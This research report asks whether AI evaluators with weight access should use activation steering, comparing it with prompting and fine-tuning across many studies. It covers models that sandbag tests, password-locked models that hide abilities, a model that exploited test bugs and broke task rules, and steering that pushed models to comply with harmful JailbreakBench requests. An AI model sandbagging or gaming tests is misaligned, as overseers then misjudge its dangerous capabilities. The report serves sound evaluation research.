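# Should capability evaluators with access to model weights spend effort on activation steering?

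## What does an evaluator with a model's weights have to decide?

A capability evaluation is meant to establish what an AI model can do, often to judge whether the model is dangerous. Most current evaluations test large language models, which are programs that read and write text. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Evaluators then give the trained model tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, answering specialist questions about pathogens, or finishing a programming job that would take an engineer a day. Some evaluators can only send text to the model and read its replies. Others have the weights, so they can also train the model further or alter its internal calculations while it runs. Activation steering alters those calculations, and the evidence on whether it is worth any of an evaluator's time is divided.

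The test result informs a decision about what a developer may do with its model. METR (2024), an organisation that measures how much new models can do on their own, described the process in an example protocol. The developer runs its model on tasks that take a person anywhere from a minute to more than a month of working time, and combines the success rates into a single score. It then adjusts the score for improvements that someone could still make to the model, and compares the result with thresholds. The thresholds determine whether the developer may keep the weights at all, given the risk of theft, and whether it may use the model in-house, deploy it, or build a bigger one. METR wanted a small team to be able to complete the whole process in about a month for a few million dollars.

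### Why a test score is a floor

A model that solves a task without cheating can do that task, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the ability. It might have misread the instructions, refused, run into a broken tool or held back. Elicitation means getting a model to show the ability it has, and latent ability is ability that the initial test doesn't reveal. No one can try every way of asking, so the best recorded performance is a lower bound on the model's ability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) points out that there are vastly more possible 20-token inputs than particles in the known universe. If an evaluator only varies the input, the model's worst possible behaviour may therefore be much worse than anything they find.

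The same holds for the figures that developers publish. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's number reflects the developer's own prompts, tools and training budget, and that an outsider with better tools or more computing power can exceed it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation method is only a claim about one testing configuration.

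A model is sandbagging when it performs below its ability on a test, whether because of an instruction, its training or a strategy of its own. Sandbagging makes a test score even less informative as a lower bound on ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves, within a formal model of testing, that a capable system can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. In that case, behavioural tests give no upper bound on ability unless the model cooperates. The theorem does not show how often real models do this.

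An evaluation result sets a floor on a model's capability only if the successes are genuine. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of a task. METR estimated its "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, over 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, when they were excluded. METR treated none of the three as a robust measurement. More elicitation would not have resolved this, because the uncertainty was about how to score the runs.

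Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually much worse than overestimating it. Suppose a model could help a novice break into a power company's network, and the evaluators miss this. The developer releases the model with light safeguards, and if it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. If the evaluators overestimate the ability instead, the result may only be a delay, since METR's advice for a model that reaches a threshold of concern is often to pause and build a better evaluation, which takes weeks or months. This is why evaluators are urged to try hard to elicit dangerous abilities before declaring a model safe, and why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls for elicitation testing before release specifically when the developer will have no control afterwards.

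That does not mean that every additional technique is worth the effort. *Frontier Lag* credits METR with showing in 2024 that, on certain tasks where a model acts as an agent, the choice of elicitation method mattered much more than the choice of model version. METR (2026) later tested whether its estimates were too low because it used plain scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's actions to its tools and return the results. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, scaffolds which those companies had tuned for their own models. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat the plain scaffold 50.7% of the time, and Codex did so 14.5% of the time. Both findings are probably right, because replacing a bad setup with a decent one can change the results greatly, while switching between decent setups may change nothing. Steering therefore has to improve on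 a decent setup to be worth the effort.

### What the weights make possible

Anyone with access to a model can prompt it. Few-shot prompting puts some solved examples before the question, and many-shot prompting uses dozens or hundreds. Evaluators outside the company can often use only prompting and scaffolding. OpenAI, for example, gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw reasoning through an online interface, which doesn't provide the weights. Steering is an option for developers, outsiders with unusually deep access, and anyone studying a model with public weights.

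Weight access adds four main tools.

- **Full fine-tuning** continues the model's training on examples of the task, usually questions with correct answers. Each step nudges all the weights so that the correct answer becomes more likely.
- **LoRA** is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. The original weight matrices stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices.
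- **Reinforcement learning** needs no worked answers, only a way to score attempts. The model tries a task many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Evaluators use it to strengthen a negative result: as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) explains, if a dangerous ability fails to surface even after reinforcement learning, the case that the model is safe gets stronger.
- **Activation steering** leaves the weights as they are and changes the numbers that the model computes while it runs.

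Developers' written commitments tend to cover the older tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such commitments, quotes one developer's promise to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and "agentic tool usage" to avoid underestimating its models. The list does not include steering. The developer got only half marks for this commitment because it had not shown that its efforts would match a determined attacker's. That test is reasonable for steering too, because if an attacker with stolen weights could gain something from steering that fine-tuning would not provide, an evaluator needs to know about it.

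### How steering works

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The vector's length is the model's width, d, which is 4,096 in many mid-sized models. Each layer computes an update from the activation and adds it to the activation, and the model predicts the next token from the final result. Researchers have found that some properties of the text or of the model's behaviour correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. Steering moves the activation along one of these directions.

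The common recipe goes like this:

1. Write two sets of examples that differ in the property of interest, for instance prompts that ask for careful work and prompts that ask for sloppy work.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at a given layer, often at the last token.
3. Average each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector v. A vector made in this way is a contrastive vector.
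4. Choose a layer and a strength a, by trying several combinations on practice questions.
5. Run the real test. Whenever the model reaches the chosen layer, replace the activation h by **h + a·v** and let the remaining layers carry on as usual.

Step 4 takes more work than it seems to. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) needed only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to compute a vector, but they still had to tune the layer and the strength. When they steered GPT-2-XL, an old model with 48 layers, towards talking about weddings, the effect peaked at layer 6, although they had expected the middle layers to work best. An evaluator who tries ten layers at five strengths has to run the practice set fifty times.

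Two variants matter for evaluation. One is a trained vector. It is added to the model in the same way, as h + a·v, but gradient descent finds it from labelled examples or rewards while the weights stay frozen. Training can produce a better vector, but it requires the same kind of data as fine-tuning, which removes part of steering's appeal.

The other variant sets the activation's position along v instead of shifting it. Take v to have length 1. Then h·v, the dot product, is the activation's coordinate along v, and the edit is

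**h becomes h − (h·v)v + t·v**

The middle term removes the existing coordinate, and the last term writes in a target t. This might matter when the coordinate varies between questions. Suppose it is 2 on one question and 9 on another, and the later layers behave differently only once it passes 10. Adding 5 gives 7 and 14, so the edit works only on the second question. Setting the coordinate to 12 works on both. A target of t = 0 erases the direction. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, take t from runs in which the model performs honestly. They report that this method, reference-grafting, recovers ability in some locked models where plain addition fails.

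All of these edits are tiny. With d = 4,096, a square weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a steering vector has 4,096 and the smallest possible LoRA on that matrix, of rank 1, has 8,192. The rank-1 LoRA trains two vectors, b and c, and for an input x it adds b, multiplied by the dot product c·x, to the matrix's output. This is similar to steering because both add a fixed direction, but LoRA can learn to add more of it for some inputs than for others, while plain steering always adds the same amount.

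In practice the difference is much larger than a factor of two, because evaluators usually apply LoRA to many matrices and at a higher rank. *Activation Flow* (2026), a study of models trained to hide an ability, compares a steering edit of 3,584 numbers with a LoRA of 10,092,544, or 2,816 times as many. A small edit needs little storage and may need few examples, but it may still take a lot of work to choose those examples, the layers and the strengths.

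### Which failures are worth fixing

Before choosing a tool, an evaluator should look at how the model fails. METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines sort failures into "spurious" ones, "real" ones and "tradeoffs".

A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a small fix removes it on practically all tasks. For example, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, say that it cannot use the internet when it has a browser, ignore the answer format, or do half the job and suggest that a human finish the rest. Bugs in the test software also count. METR advises evaluators to fix every such failure, including those that first appear in the final test. The evaluator can repair the cause and rerun the task, patch that one step and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Two signs help to identify these failures. An attentive person with no special expertise can spot and correct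 them, and they keep recurring in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard a task is.

A real failure is one with no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or loses track of something it read much earlier. METR wants evaluators to make an honest attempt to reduce these failures on a separate set of practice tasks, then count any that still occur in the final test.

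A failure that reflects a tradeoff is easy to fix on any one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. METR's example is a model that checks each step so carefully that it exhausts its token budget. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but make it do worse on tasks that need care. The evaluator may patch such failures as if they were spurious, or work on the most important types during practice and accept the rest.

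Steering seems most likely to help with spurious failures of disposition, such as refusals and wrong assumptions about the situation, because these are broad tendencies that a single direction might shift. But METR can already address these failures easily by adding a few sentences to the prompt, changing the scaffold, or doing a small amount of fine-tuning. Real failures are by definition those that remain after the easy remedies have been tried, so a gain from steering would be worth more there, but it is harder to see why a fixed push along one direction should repair a chain of technical reasoning.

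Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should be able to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that another team would be unlikely to do much better on the test. METR concedes that if someone tried a hundred strategies, one might well produce a large gain within a week, so evaluators have to vouch only that no known approach would predictably do so. By this standard, an evaluator can skip steering as long as its gains are small or erratic. But if a steering method reliably raised scores on a certain kind of model, an evaluator would have to try it on such a model before making the declaration.

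METR also proposed testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether the lock lowers the final score. It presented this test as an ideal rather than a requirement.

These guidelines are a first draft that is still in use. METR called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". At the time, it had not run a full evaluation using them or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups. On its resource page, which labels the material version 0.1, METR warns that evaluators will underestimate a model if they miss fixable failures and overestimate it if they excuse real ones as spurious. As of 16 November 2026, no revised version had appeared in METR's *Notes*, its series of shorter research updates. Its current guidance, *How we recommend assessing risks of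 loss of control*, covers other topics, such as how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether its AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it read through failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model did not have. Excluding them raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR noted that this procedure is biased because it looks for faults only in tasks the model failed. The change was also small compared with the confidence interval, which ran from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. To rule out other causes of underperformance, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically and that no one had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.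 METR did not verify these assurances independently, which an evaluator with the weights could have tried to do.

### The hope that steering would reach further

The idea that steering might find capabilities other methods miss goes back to Turner and colleagues, who argued that prompting and fine-tuning do not bring out everything a model can do. They called the remainder an "elicitation overhang". They noted that asking a model to think step by step, or showing it a few solved examples, can raise its scores considerably without giving it any new information about the problem. If such simple changes to the text reveal so much, the model may have other abilities that cannot be brought out through text at all.

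They illustrate this with a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics. But its training data contained no eloquent mathematics, so an accurate imitator will assign it a very low probability, and perhaps no prompt will produce it. Steering could in principle activate both mechanisms at once.

It is a good argument for trying, but the experiments in the paper, which Turner and colleagues have since extended to newer models, test something easier. With the wedding vector at its best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in over 90% of its continuations, against about 2% without it. On OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text somewhat less fluent. The prompting baseline scored 0.200, worse than no intervention. Steering left general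 knowledge intact. These results concern what a model talks about and in what tone. The two results that matter most to an evaluator are missing. No experiment in this set tests whether a steered model can solve a problem that it previously failed, and Turner and colleagues chose not to compare their method with fine-tuning because they were interested in lighter interventions.

Testing the hope requires a measure of how much hidden ability an intervention brings back. The usual one is the share of the gap recovered:

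**(score after the intervention − low score) / (full score − low score)**

Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 when it holds back and 80 when it does not. With steering, it scores 60. Steering has recovered 30 of the 50 missing points, a share of 0.6. A share of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and a negative share means it lowered the score. The share can also be slightly above 1 if the steered model scores higher than the model did at its supposed full strength.

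The formula works only when someone knows the full score. Le and colleagues know it for their password-locked models because they can enter the password and measure it. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model can measure the low score of 30 and perhaps the steered score of 60, but can't tell whether the model is able to score 80. The formula is also unreliable when the gap between the low and full scores is small. If those scores are 30 and 34 on a test of a hundred questions, two lucky answers are enough to report that steering recovered half of the missing ability.

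## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning on the same task?

Few researchers have run prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same task. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which proposes criteria for comparing ways of adapting a model, points out that most work on steering compares one steering method with another or with a prompt, and seldom with fine-tuning. Evaluators most need the comparison with fine-tuning, because anyone who can steer a model can also fine-tune it. In the studies that make the comparison, steering tends to look good when the prompt is weak or the fine-tuning baseline is poor, although a few recent methods do better against stronger baselines.

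### The Gemini study

The clearest case comes from Google DeepMind, where Alex Turner, who had led the early work on activation engineering, and Mark Kurzeja tested steering on Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model family that is now several generations old. They wanted to bring out everything a model knows, which is close to an evaluator's aim. Earlier papers had suggested that steering vectors could add to the gains from fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, and Turner and Kurzeja wanted to see whether this held for a production model.

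Contrastive vectors had worked on Gemini 1.0 but didn't seem to work on 1.5, so the team trained vectors with BiDPO instead. Each training example is a question with a correct and an incorrect answer. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it favours the correct answer and subtracting it favours the incorrect one. The questions came from the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The team used 256 questions for training and another 256 for validation.

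The table gives the gains in percentage points on two successive versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, each of which scored about 75% without help.

| Method | First version | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| 256-shot prompting | +4 | +20 |
| Trained vector | +16 | +17.6 |
| LoRA | +17.8 | +20 or more |
| LoRA and vector together | +19 | no better than LoRA alone |

On the first version, the vector looked effective. It improved the score four times as much as putting all 256 training questions in the prompt, and it nearly matched a LoRA that would have about 12,800 times as many parameters on a 50-layer model. One training step on one question raised the validation score by more than 10 points. Combining the vector with LoRA gave the best score, but its lead of about 1.5 points over LoRA alone was smaller than the standard error of 1.7. The benefit also seemed to carry over to HaluEval, which tests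 whether a model recognises made-up answers. Accuracy on one part of it rose from 25% to 56%.

After Google updated Flash, the model was no better at TruthfulQA without help, but it was much better at following instructions and learning from examples in its prompt. The steering vector raised accuracy slightly more than before, to 92.6%, while many-shot prompting reached 95% and LoRA did at least as well. The gap between the vector and many-shot prompting is about six of the 256 questions, so the result doesn't show that the vector was worse, but it does remove the reason for using one.

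Steering's other advantages disappeared too. Adding the vector to LoRA no longer helped. LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples, which undercut the argument that steering needs less data. The team could also no longer get a statistically significant gain from a single example. On the first version, a judge model had preferred the steered model's free-form answers 56.6% of the time. On the next version, steering made those answers slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed with blind ratings of paired answers. A group inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred one with a system prompt.

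Some of the early success came from a labelling error that had swapped the correct and incorrect answers in HaluEval, so the jump from 25% to 56% meant that the model was choosing wrong answers more often. With the right labels, the vectors at best left performance unchanged. The researchers also came to regard the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA as a poor dataset, and suspected that the vector had only captured patterns in how the answers were written. The same doubt applies to LoRA and many-shot prompting, because they learned from the same questions. If the suspicion is correct, a gain of 16 or 20 points is weak evidence of what the model knows.

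Kurzeja and Turner called the result "largely negative" and said that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had been sceptical of steering, had predicted it better than they had. The first version of the model had been unusually bad at learning from examples in its prompt, and they thought they could have saved a lot of time by noticing this sooner.

Still, on the first version, the vector raised the score 12 points higher than the prompt did. Without steering, an evaluator who couldn't fine-tune that model would have badly underestimated its score, though one who could fine-tune it would have found the same 12 points with LoRA.

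### Getting a concept into the text

The most widely used comparison of the three approaches is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), a Stanford benchmark built around concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model gets an ordinary instruction, such as to explain how to sort a list, and the method under test has to make it work the concept into its answer. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept.

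A second language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it addresses the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. This lowers the score of a vector so strong that the model writes only about the concept. The researchers choose the steering strength on half of the test instructions and report the score on the other half.

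Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning and then steering. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.075. The best steering method, a trained vector called ReFT-r1, scored 0.630, and a contrastive vector scored 0.322.

Later work has closed much of that gap in three ways. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed how the vector is trained. Their method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector to make the model prefer the answer with the concept when the concept is added, and the ordinary answer when it is subtracted. This raised the score of a single vector on the 9B model to 0.892. They also tested the Gemini study's method under its original name, BiPO, and its vectors scored only 0.217. They suspect that BiPO keeps the model too close to its normal behaviour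 to produce something as odd as a programming answer about a bridge. BiPO nearly matched LoRA on TruthfulQA but did very poorly here, so a ranking of steering methods on one benchmark may not hold on another.

*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to produce the steering vectors. This network starts as a copy of the model with some of the later layers removed. It takes as input the concept's description and the model's activations on the current instruction, and produces a vector for that combination. After training on about 16,000 concepts, it scored 1.091 on the 9B model for concepts from its training, level with prompting. On new concepts it scored 0.934, against 1.091 for prompting.

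The most successful approach imitates prompting directly. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran a model on the same text with and without an instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other, to see what the instruction does inside the model. They found that it changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their replacement, PSR, lets the strength depend on the activation:

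**h becomes h + a·λ(h)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)**

Training finds the vector v along with w and b, which determine how strongly to apply v at each token. The version of PSR that did best on AxBench acts at every layer, and its training minimises the difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produces. It scored 1.120 on the 9B model, slightly above the prompt.

The scores below are for Gemma 2 on the same sets of 500 concepts.

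| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not reported |
| LoRA, original AxBench result | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer, familiar concepts | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR at all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

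The LoRA rows look suspicious because LoRA does worse on the larger model, while prompts and vectors all do better. LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations and can adjust it to the input, also does worse. With RePS training it scores 0.805 on the 2B model but only 0.436 on Gemma 3 27B, where a plain vector reaches 1.269. Adding a fixed vector at one layer amounts to training a single bias term, so a method with much more freedom shouldn't do far worse unless something has gone wrong in training, such as a bad learning rate or overfitting to 72 pairs of answers. Wu and colleagues gave every method the same number of tuning runs, 72 on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on the Gemma 3 models, but they concede that a more thorough search might find higher scores for LoRA and LoReFT. Until someone does that search, the table can't support the claim that steering beats fine-tuning on large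 models.

A bigger problem for capability evaluators is that AxBench doesn't measure ability. None of its tasks has a correct answer, and every model it tests can already write about a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge. A high score means that a method controls what the model talks about without spoiling the response. Prompting has a natural advantage at this because you can simply ask the model to mention something. Prompting's win on AxBench is therefore weak evidence against using steering to find hidden abilities, and PSR's narrow win over prompting is equally weak evidence in favour.

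PSR also has a built-in limitation for this purpose. To train it, someone needs successful examples of the target behaviour, and in most of Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments those came from the model's own responses to a prompt. An evaluator who already has a prompt that brings out an ability has little use for a vector that imitates it. (The method could still beat the prompt somewhat, because training keeps only the responses where the prompt worked.)

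Other tests of this kind give similar results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measures control over language, sentiment and personality at levels from coarse to fine. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored around 3.0 at every level. Scores fell from 2.76 at the coarsest level to 0.07 at the finest for a contrastive vector, and from 2.94 to 1.72 for a vector trained with RePS. Adding solved examples to the prompt widened prompting's lead. Steering could therefore match a prompt for broad tendencies but not for specific goals, and capability evaluations usually involve specific tasks.

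Sparse autoencoders are networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features, each of which can serve as a steering vector. They did badly on AxBench at first, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got them close to the reference LoRA score by using labelled data to choose the features. That score is a modest standard, given the results in the LoRA rows.

### Tasks with correct answers

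There is less evidence on tasks with right and wrong answers, but it bears more directly on capability evaluation. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) studies syllogisms. Language models tend to call an argument valid when its conclusion sounds true and invalid when it sounds false. For example, they may reject "All things that have fins live in the desert; dolphins have fins; therefore dolphins live in the desert", although the conclusion follows from the premises.

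The steering method is more elaborate than adding a fixed vector. The researchers replaced the ordinary words in each syllogism with letters and recorded the model's activations on this abstract version. They then trained a small network at several middle layers to predict the abstract activations from the ordinary ones. During the test, the method blends these predictions into the model's activations, so that the model processes a word like "dolphins" more as if it were the letter X. The fine-tuning baseline was PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, and the prompting baseline was chain-of-thought, which asks the model to reason step by step.

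Each method's score is its overall accuracy, reduced in proportion to the gap in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. For example, a model that is 80% accurate with a gap of 30 points scores 80 × 0.7 = 56. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 50.8 without help, 81.7 with chain-of-thought, 95.4 with steering and 98.6 with fine-tuning. For Gemma 2 9B the figures were 51.8, 69.9, 98.0 and 98.8. Steering outscored fine-tuning only on Mistral 7B, which scored 30.2 without help, 34.3 with chain-of-thought, 96.1 with steering and 88.1 with fine-tuning.

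Steering did about as well as fine-tuning, and both did far better than prompting. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the steering scores are averaged over three splits of the data and the baseline scores come from only one. Steering also used a lot of labelled data, around 1,850 of the 2,780 English syllogisms in each round of training. Anyone with that many labelled examples could fine-tune instead and would get much the same estimate of these models' ability. The study does show that prompting can miss a very large amount of ability, even on a simple logical task.

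Steering might have a better claim when data is scarce. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tested this on 11 tasks with only ten worked completions for each. Their method, CLAS, first finds a direction d at each layer, using up to 200 prompts labelled for whether they contain the relevant concept. It then uses the ten completions to learn how far to push:

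**h becomes h + (c·h + c₀)·d**

CLAS trains only c and c₀. It has almost the same form as a rank-1 LoRA, except that it fixes one of the two vectors in advance, so it falls between steering and fine-tuning.

CLAS averaged 86.3% over ten tasks on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 78.8% for LoRA, 76.8% for ReFT (which, like LoReFT, trains an edit to the activations) and 64.0% for steering at a fixed strength. CLAS also led on Llama 3.1 70B, with 88.4% to ReFT's 84.9% and LoRA's 77.9%. It matched LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, but scored below both LoRA and ReFT on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. Tuning CLAS on the 70B model took less than four minutes per task, while searching for the best fixed strength took almost three hours.

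These averages come from tests without a prompt telling the model what to do. The main comparison omits that prompt for CLAS and the other methods because the aim is to produce the behaviour without asking for it. The full results include such a prompt, and the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show that it changes the comparison.

| Model | Prompt without the task | Prompt with the task | Fixed steering | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
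|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 | 90 | 30 | 88 | 76 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34 | 92 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 88 | 54 | 92 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 56 | 6 | 28 | 54 | 60 |

CLAS raises Qwen's accuracy by 56 points compared with an uninformative prompt, but lowers it by 2 points compared with an informative one that specifies the task. Each test had only 50 problems, so CLAS's 4-point lead over the informative prompt on the two larger Llama models amounts to two problems. Across ten tasks, Qwen averages 86.8% with the informative prompt and 86.3% with CLAS. Most of the apparent gain in ability therefore comes from using a baseline prompt without the task instruction, which an evaluator would never leave out.

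Steering sometimes scores higher than prompting. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% with the informative prompt and 78% with the steering method CLAS. Fine-tuning on the same ten completions gave 80% with LoRA and 84% with ReFT, so here too the gain didn't require steering.

CLAS clearly won only on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that models normally refuse. Models complied 65% to 88% of the time with CLAS and 39% to 76% with fixed steering, compared with at most 14% with prompting and 2% with LoRA or ReFT. This matters to evaluators because a refusal can hide a dangerous ability. But LoRA's failure here probably reflects this set-up more than fine-tuning in general. Heyman and Vandeputte cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ordinary tasks accidentally overrode a model's guardrails, so a deliberate attempt should do better than 2%. Hsu and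 colleagues tried LoRA and ReFT at higher ranks without consistent gains, which suggests that the ten examples were the constraint. These results are a reasonable argument for trying a vector when an evaluator has only ten examples.

### Harder mathematics

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of steering on reasoning. For each of 160 problems from MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, they paired a correct solution by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with the tested model's own attempt. They then used several methods to compute steering directions from the differences in activations. They chose the layer and strength using another 60 problems and tested on the remaining 280. They also applied the same settings to 40 problems from AMC 2023 and 30 from AIME 2024, two American mathematics competitions.

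On MATH500, the best steering method scored higher than an added instruction on Qwen3 8B (84.3% against 79.3%) and Gemma 2 9B (51.1% against 47.9%), but slightly lower on Llama 3.1 8B (51.8% against 52.1%). Accuracy without intervention was 81.4% on Qwen, 50.4% on Gemma and 48.6% on Llama. Steering's largest lead over the prompt, on Qwen, is 14 problems out of 280, and its gain over no intervention on that model is 8 problems. These figures slightly overstate steering's performance because they use the best of five or six methods, selected after the test.

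The results on the other competitions look more dramatic but are based on very few problems. One steering method raised Qwen's AIME score from 10% to 26.7%, or from 3 correct answers to 8. Prompting led to 6 correct answers, and the ordinary contrastive vector left the score at 3. The same steering method raised Llama's AMC score from 10 correct answers to 14 but lowered its AIME score from 2 to 1. With so few problems, it's hard to tell better reasoning from luck.

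RealControlBench has no fine-tuning baseline for these tasks, and its prompt is an instruction without solved examples. The steering methods, however, used 160 correct solutions from a much stronger model, which could also have been used for fine-tuning or many-shot prompting. Even a solid gain from steering would therefore not have shown that it was the best use of that data. The models had also already been through instruction training, so the results may not apply to vectors trained with rewards on base models.

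On the benchmark's tasks outside mathematics, how steering compared with prompting depended on the goal. When the task was to obey a formatting rule, such as writing only in lowercase, prompting succeeded 90% to 96% of the time and the best steering methods 28% to 39%, even though the researchers chose the steering settings on the same questions they used for the final score. No steering method got a model to end its answer with a specified sentence. On multi-turn tool use, where a model has to act over a whole conversation, steering did slightly better than prompting. The best steering method completed 10.5% of the conversations on Qwen, compared with 9.5% for prompting and 8.3% for the unmodified model.

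### Steering on top of a prompt

The most encouraging evidence for steering comes from combining it with a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on IFEval, where a script checks whether the model has followed an instruction about the format or language of its answer. Steering alone usually did worse than the prompt, but adding single-layer PSR steering to the prompt gave higher accuracy than the prompt alone on all four models.

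- **Phi-3-mini:** 72.5% and 89.8%
- **Gemma 2 2B:** 66.8% and 83.2%
- **Mistral 7B:** 61.8% and 85.5%
- **Gemma 2 9B:** 85.7% and 93.1%

Coherence fell by 6 points on Mistral and by much less on Gemma 2 9B. But these are large gains over a prompt that already contains the instruction, unlike the GSM8K results above. They also fit the idea that steering helps with spurious failures, since a model that ignores a formatting rule is usually able to follow it.

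But the vector was derived from examples of successful answers, while the prompt gave only the instruction. Many-shot prompting or a LoRA trained on the same answers might have gained just as much, but the experiment tested neither. The Gemini study had the same problem, where adding a vector to LoRA seemed to help on one version of the model but not on the next.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a contrastive method that beats older ones by a wide margin. Prompting still wins on AxBench, but the new method beats prompting on TruthfulQA with all three models tested. That lead is also open to question. On Gemini 1.5, the size of such a lead depended almost entirely on how well the model learned from its prompt, and the researchers came to doubt that TruthfulQA measured truthfulness at all. An evaluator who sees a vector beat a prompt can easily test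 the lead by adding the vector's training examples to the prompt, and then by training a LoRA on them.

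## Does steering tell an evaluator more about base models?

Most of the models in these comparisons had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas a base model has only learned to predict the next piece of text. It may solve a mathematics question, but it may also write three more questions or ramble until it reaches the length limit. Evaluators work with base models when a developer plans to publish one, or when they want to know what a model could become after further training. Steering has produced some of its largest gains on base models, including one from under 1% to 74% on school mathematics, though four solved examples in the prompt would have produced most of that gain.

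### Why a small push goes so far

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Without solved examples in the prompt, the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but they could still solve hard problems given enough attempts. Scoring a base model on one attempt per question therefore understates what it can do, and anything that makes it behave more like a test-taker can raise its score a lot.

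The program that reads the answers can make the gap look bigger still. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning. When Lyu scored their answers with programs copied from public code, the trained models' accuracy on three multiple-choice tests was 22.5 points higher on average. Lyu then rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts an answer wherever the model states it, and the gain shrank to 4.0 points. Most of the public programs looked first for an answer in a LaTeX box, such as `\boxed{B}`, which the trained models used more often. The base models had mostly written something like "The correct answer is B".

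Formatting doesn't explain every gain. On mathematics problems, both kinds of model boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that Lyu's program could read, so formatting accounted for almost none of the gain. The same was true of the multiple-choice gain on a 32B pair trained with a different recipe. Still, rereading stored outputs takes little effort, and an evaluator can do it before working with the model's activations.

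Reinforcement learning on a single problem can also improve a base model's scores substantially. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), it raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math 7B by 17.8%, and training on four problems worked as well as training on about 1,200. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so most of the 17.8% gain presumably came from a change in how the model approaches problems.

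### From 0.63% to 74%

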